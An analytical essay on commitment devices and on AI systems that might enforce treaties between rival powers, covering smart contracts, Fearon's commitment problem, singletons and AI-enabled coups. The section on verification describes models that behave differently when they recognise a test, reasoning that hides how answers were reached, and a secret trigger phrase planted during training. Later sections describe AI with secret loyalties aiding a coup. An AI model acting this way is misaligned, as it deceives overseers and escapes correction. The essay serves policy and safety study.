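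HAWK's designers learned of the weakness before anyone depended on the scheme, so withdrawing it meant losing years of work but did not harm users. A contract that nobody can change, by contrast, has to withstand every model released during its lifetime. If each year's models had a 10 per cent chance of finding a fatal flaw, the contract would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

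### Binding or fixable

This leaves the designer of a commitment device with the same conflict as the time-locked vault. A rule that nobody can change can't be corrected, but if somebody can change it, the other parties have to trust that person. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls smart contracts "a dumb idea", arguing that a human process is a security feature. Human intervention did protect The DAO's investors when Ethereum's community got their money back, but a commitment device is meant to work without it.

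To see what the choice depends on, suppose a contract holds $100 million and the first attacker to find a flaw takes all of it. A repair committee would fix half of the flaws in time, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that its members steal the money or lose their keys to a thief who takes it.

| | Yearly chance that an attacker would find a flaw | Expected yearly loss if nobody can change the contract | Expected yearly loss with a repair committee |
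|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a proof** | 5% | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| **With a proof** | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $1.25 million |

With these numbers, the committee is worth having only if the chance of a flaw is above 2 per cent a year. Good proofs therefore strengthen the case for rules that nobody can change, and good attackers weaken it. But the designer has to decide at the start whether to have a committee, and can't add one later if the chance of a flaw rises. If that chance began at 0.5 per cent and doubled every year as models improved, it would reach 2 per cent after two years.

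Proofs that are quick to produce could soften the conflict. The parties could fix the specification permanently and let anyone replace the code, as long as they prove that the new version meets the specification. A committee could then repair a bug but couldn't give itself the money if the specification ruled that out. This would have been impractical when each proof took experts years. The parties would still be stuck with any mistake in the specification and with the program that checks the proofs. Relying on that program is a concern after the problems with Lean in August.

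Broken cryptography is harder to fix, because repairs usually depend on it. If somebody learns to forge the signatures on a chip's firmware updates, the approvers can still send out a repair, but the chip can't distinguish it from a forged update. To prevent this, the designers would have to build in a second signature scheme, based on a different mathematical problem, and require both signatures from the start. Longer keys and a second scheme make a chip slower and more expensive, and the designers would have to accept this before anyone has found an attack.

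The conflict is mildest when a commitment is short. An atomic swap locks its assets for 48 hours at most, so an attacker has little time to find a flaw, and the traders can use better code next time. A treaty on AI chips might have to last for decades. Its members could renew it every year with corrected rules, but each renewal would give members a chance to leave.

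## AI systems as enforcers of agreements between rivals

A treaty that members can leave at each renewal gives little protection to a state that expects to be weaker by the next one. Its rival could use the renewal to demand better terms, and can't credibly promise not to. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this problem can cause a war even when both sides would prefer a settlement. Several recent proposals would use AI to make such promises binding. They depend on both sides being able to check what the AI would do, and an AI powerful enough to enforce agreements between great powers might also be able to rule them.

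### Fighting now for fear of a later peace

Suppose two states can divide a prize worth 100 next year or fight over it now. A war costs each side 10. The declining side would have a 50 per cent chance of winning today but only a 20 per cent chance next year.

| | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
|---|---|---|
| **War now** | 40 | 40 |
| **Division next year** | 10 to 30 | 70 to 90 |
| **Binding promise made now** | 45 | 55 |

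If the declining side fights now, it gets 40 on average, which is 50 minus the war's cost of 10. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 10 to it and 70 to the rising side, so the rising side would never have to leave it more than 30 and could leave it as little as 10. The declining side therefore does better to fight now. Promising it 45 would be better for both sides than war, but next year the rising side would have no reason to keep the promise.

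In this example, the declining side is certain to fight if its chance of winning will fall by more than 20 percentage points, because the two sides' costs of war add up to 20. If the fall is smaller, peace depends on how generous the declining side expects the rising side to be.

Both sides agree about the odds and judge each other's motives correctly. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

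A state that falls behind in AI could face a steeper decline. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a country that builds AI far more capable than people and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country can constrain it. That country could break any earlier promise without penalty. In the example, the declining side's chance of winning would drop from 50 per cent to zero, and it could expect at most 10 next year. The two sides may also disagree about the odds of winning, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs.

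Nuclear weapons weaken the argument, since a nuclear war would cost far more than 10. If it cost each side 60, fighting now would be worth −10 to the declining side, which would do better to wait even if it then lost everything. Limited attacks, such as sabotage of a rival's data centres, therefore seem the greater danger, although they could escalate.

A promise can prevent a war even if the other side doesn't fully believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that the United States would find it hard to commit itself not to trample its rivals if they were very confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. It would be easier if they were unsure. Suppose the rising side promises the declining side 45 but would leave it only 10 if it broke its word. If the shift in power is certain, the declining side must be at least 86 per cent confident in the promise to wait.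 If there is an even chance that power won't shift, and the two sides would then share the prize equally, 57 per cent is enough.

The rising side could also limit its own growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't always do this, given that they have created demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes to reassure each other. A verified cap on AI training would be a similar measure. But a lead in AI can also come from better algorithms, which are easier to hide than chips.

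### Building the promise into the AI

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would go through these steps:

1. It looks for ways in which its goal or plan might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provisions and works out what they could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty has set up.
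4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

The agent could save computing power by reserving the full analysis for doubtful cases, much as people consult a lawyer only when they are unsure.

If agents like these ran much of the rising state's economy and armed forces, its leaders couldn't simply order the agents to stop giving the declining state its 45. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that promises to share the benefits of AI could become almost irrevocable. Inspectors might also need to see fewer secrets, because they would check the agents instead of everything the agents do. An agent could also apply rules that depend on intent, which a chip can't detect. For example, an agent that searches a program for flaws may have information about what the results are for.

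AI agents without such limits could make treaties less reliable than they are now. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might breach a treaty on its own initiative because the government would benefit. Other states couldn't tell whether an official had ordered the breach, and might assume the worst.

The proposal covers only the agents that the treaty names. If the treaty named only the defence ministry's agents, for example, the government could give the forbidden work to another department or have people do it instead.

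Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers stronger measures for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Each state could give an AI system the power to destroy some of that state's own resources if it broke the agreement. In the example, the rising side gains 35 by cutting its rival's share from 45 to 10, so its AI system would have to destroy more than 35 to remove the temptation. Each state could also have an AI retaliate automatically against the other's breaches. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a crude version of this, called Dead Hand, to launch its nuclear missiles after an attack even if few people were left to give the order. An AI could match its response to the size of the breach.

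Forethought also suggests that the rivals build a military together, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to deter either side from breaking the deal. A human world police force has never been feasible, partly because every government would want to capture it. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

*Freeing Thucydides*, an openly speculative essay, takes its title from the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war between a rising power and a declining one. It argues that AI may end sustained competition for control of the future in one of two ways. One actor may outgrow all the others. If nobody does and the outcome stays uncertain, the rivals would gain by using AI to negotiate a settlement in which they give up their military power in exchange for whatever they can get. They can't do this today because the first to disarm would be defenseless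 against the others. An AI enforcer would solve that problem, and the rivals wouldn't have to trust it completely, as long as the settlement was better than the alternative.

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals. This objection is strong against written promises but weaker against an AI enforcer that already controls the relevant weapons when the balance of power shifts. The rivals would have to build that enforcer before the shift, however. If AI makes power shift faster, they will have less time to build it, and a state that expects to win soon will have less reason to help.

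### What each side would have to check

Leskelä classifies the ways AI systems could make credible commitments to each other. Most of these methods could also apply to an AI that enforces a treaty between states.

| Approach | What each side must verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent design** | The AI's inner workings will lead to the promised behaviour | Trained networks are hard to read, and an AI could prepare a breach elsewhere before the inspection |
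| **Central arbitrator**, a more capable AI that judges whether promises are sincere | Nobody biased the arbitrator while building it | It may cost more than the deals are worth |
| **Network of trust**, in which A and C deal through B, whom both trust | Every link in the chain is sound | The links depend on shared designs or history |
| **Automatic device** with fixed triggers | The device and its sensors work, and nobody has arranged a way round them | It is too crude for complex deals and can react to false alarms |
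| **Delegation** to an agent with different goals | The agent really has those goals | The agent may be as hard to read as whoever appointed it |
| **Repetition** | The other side has kept its word before | Honesty when little is at stake proves little about a breach that could end the contest |

A jointly built enforcer combines the first two approaches. Leskelä doubts that superior intelligence would be enough to read another mind, and mentions that humans still understand little of the nervous system of a worm with only 302 neurons.

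Current methods come closest to showing which AI is running. If both sides trust the chip, attestation would let each detect whether the other had swapped in a different model. But it doesn't show how the model will behave.

If the AI kept the treaty in 3,000 independent tests, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that it would break the treaty in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases. But they would struggle to convincingly stage the most important case, in which a government is about to win outright and orders the AI to stand aside. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Inspectors can't rely on a model's written reasoning either. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned language models about customary international law, the models described the correct method for identifying it but hadn't used that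 method to reach their answers. Training a model not to write down bad intentions can also teach it to hide them.

One side could also plant a secret instruction during training. If a ten-word phrase made the enforcer take that side's orders, and each word could be any of 10,000, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible phrases, too many to test. Joint supervision of the training would make this harder, but each side would have to watch the data, the code and the chips for the whole run. A mathematical proof could not rule out such an instruction without an exact statement of what it means to keep the treaty.

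*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states might not need a full explanation of how AI agents reason. They could test the agents until both sides were satisfied with their rulings, much as people accept judges whose minds they can't read. This seems reasonable for a trade agreement, but it is less reassuring for an AI that commands an army, because appeal courts can correct a judge who goes wrong, and judges don't command soldiers.

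Even an AI that both sides understood perfectly would be of little use if a government could cut its power or keep weapons outside its control. Finding those weapons would be the same problem that inspectors face when they look for undeclared chips. At present, AI looks suitable for enforcing agreements whose failure both sides could survive, but not for a settlement in which they give up their armies.

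The difficulty of verification has the benefit of hindering threats more than trades. Leskelä notes that most ways of proving a commitment need some cooperation from the other side. A trading partner has reason to cooperate, but the target of a threat can refuse to look at the proof. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since they work better for threats than for complicated bargains.

### An enforcer with no one above it

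An AI that could bind every great power would come close to being a singleton, which Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also leave most decisions to others and enforce only a few background rules, such as a ban on war.

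Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. His main argument against it is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. Today, a badly governed state may lose ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate or copy the institutions of more successful countries, and other states may intervene. None of these corrections would work against a bad singleton.

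An AI system can hold a great power to an agreement by force only if it is strong enough to defeat that power or controls its weapons. Either way, nobody outside could overrule the system if it misread the treaty. The designers could give the founding governments a joint override, but those governments would then have power over every country that hadn't signed. Without an override, any mistake in the rules would be permanent.

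Suppose rivalry between great powers carries a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophic war each year. An enforcer would remove that risk but has a 5 per cent chance of turning out badly from the start. If the two disasters were equally bad, the enforcer would be the safer choice over any period longer than about five years. But the survivors of a war might rebuild under different governments, whereas Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever. The enforcer's 5 per cent risk would then deserve much more weight.

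### Replacing the people who can refuse

AI could also concentrate power within a single country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Someone trying to seize power illegally needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the state, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Once AI systems can do this work, a small group could seize power without those soldiers and officials.

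Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways to seize power with AI. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone involved in developing the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might persist as they helped to build their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

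*Treaty-Following AI* gives similar reasons why AI agents might carry out orders that people would resist. Without special training, they might have no moral objection, and they would be less likely to tell the press. They also wouldn't have to fear prison, foreign sanctions or a later government that judged their actions differently. Rich's point that soldiers can limit a ruler's power by refusing orders would not apply to an army of such agents.

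Treaty-following agents would restore some of this ability to refuse, and a treaty could forbid them to help with coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help anyone seize power, and be audited for secret loyalties. But whoever trains the agents decides what they refuse. An agreement between governments also doesn't protect people from those governments, because two leaders with armies of loyal AI could keep every promise to each other and still take whatever they liked from everyone else.

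Defenders of AI-enforced agreements reply that shared control would be better than the likely alternative, in which one side wins everything. Forethought argues that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave people with nowhere else to go. If there were even two separate systems, people could compare them, and the systems could compete and trade. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies.

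This reply is persuasive if the choice is between sharing power and losing it to one winner. Its strength also depends on how the parties share control. If the enforcer has a single chain of command and two people hold the keys to it, either could take over by stealing or buying the other's key. Shared control is more durable if each side keeps enough territory, computing power and skilled people to resist a takeover, but each side then keeps some ability to break the agreement.

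### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Forethought argues that some good agreements are possible only because nobody knows what will happen. Insurance is one example, since nobody will insure a house that has already burned down. People usually advise against making permanent decisions about a future they don't understand, but these agreements depend on that uncertainty.

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will be left with 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000. Forethought assumes that both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so an even chance of ending up with 1 or 10,000 units is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100. The deal gives each side 50 times that amount.

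As one side pulls ahead, it demands more. The same assumptions give these minimum shares:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 100 | 100 |
| **80%** | 1,585 | 6 |
| **92%** | 4,786 | 2 |
| **99%** | 9,120 | 1.1 |

The leader would accept an equal division until its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Once it is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to share anything. Forethought concludes that both sides should want to sign early, and that an even split would also leave the world with more than one set of values.

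The same assumptions make the deal easier to enforce. A state that already has 5,000 units gains relatively little by taking the other 5,000. If a failed attempt would leave it with 1 unit, an enforcer with more than about an 8 per cent chance of stopping the attempt would deter it. But if each extra unit were worth as much as the last, the enforcer would need about a 50 per cent chance, and the state would value an even chance of taking everything as much as the equal split. As in Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI race, the outcome depends heavily on whether leaders want security or dominance.

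The main argument against early deals is that people would make irreversible choices before they were wise enough. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People or governments could similarly sign away resources in space because they can't yet imagine a use for them. Citizens who had no say in the agreement, and people not yet born, would also have to live with it.

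Forethought suggests several safeguards. Parties could commit only a limited fraction of their future resources, say 10 per cent. They could agree to cancel the deal if a later AI model, chosen by agreed criteria, judged it unwise given what they knew when they signed. They could also settle who owns the resources without settling how the owners may use them. Forethought still supports such deals only tentatively. It thinks sharing agreements between great powers are the most promising kind of early deal but also the hardest to achieve, and worries that leaders may find AI enforcement too strange and untested to accept.

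Another safeguard is an expiry date. A first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But an expiry date brings back Fearon's problem. If one side expects to be much weaker when the agreement ends, it may prefer to fight beforehand, and both sides have reason to race for a stronger position in the next negotiation. The parties could instead fix the division of resources permanently and review only the AI that enforces it. Whoever was stronger at the review could still refuse to approve a new enforcer until the other side gave up part of its share, so the existing AI would have to stay in charge until both sides agreed on a replacement.
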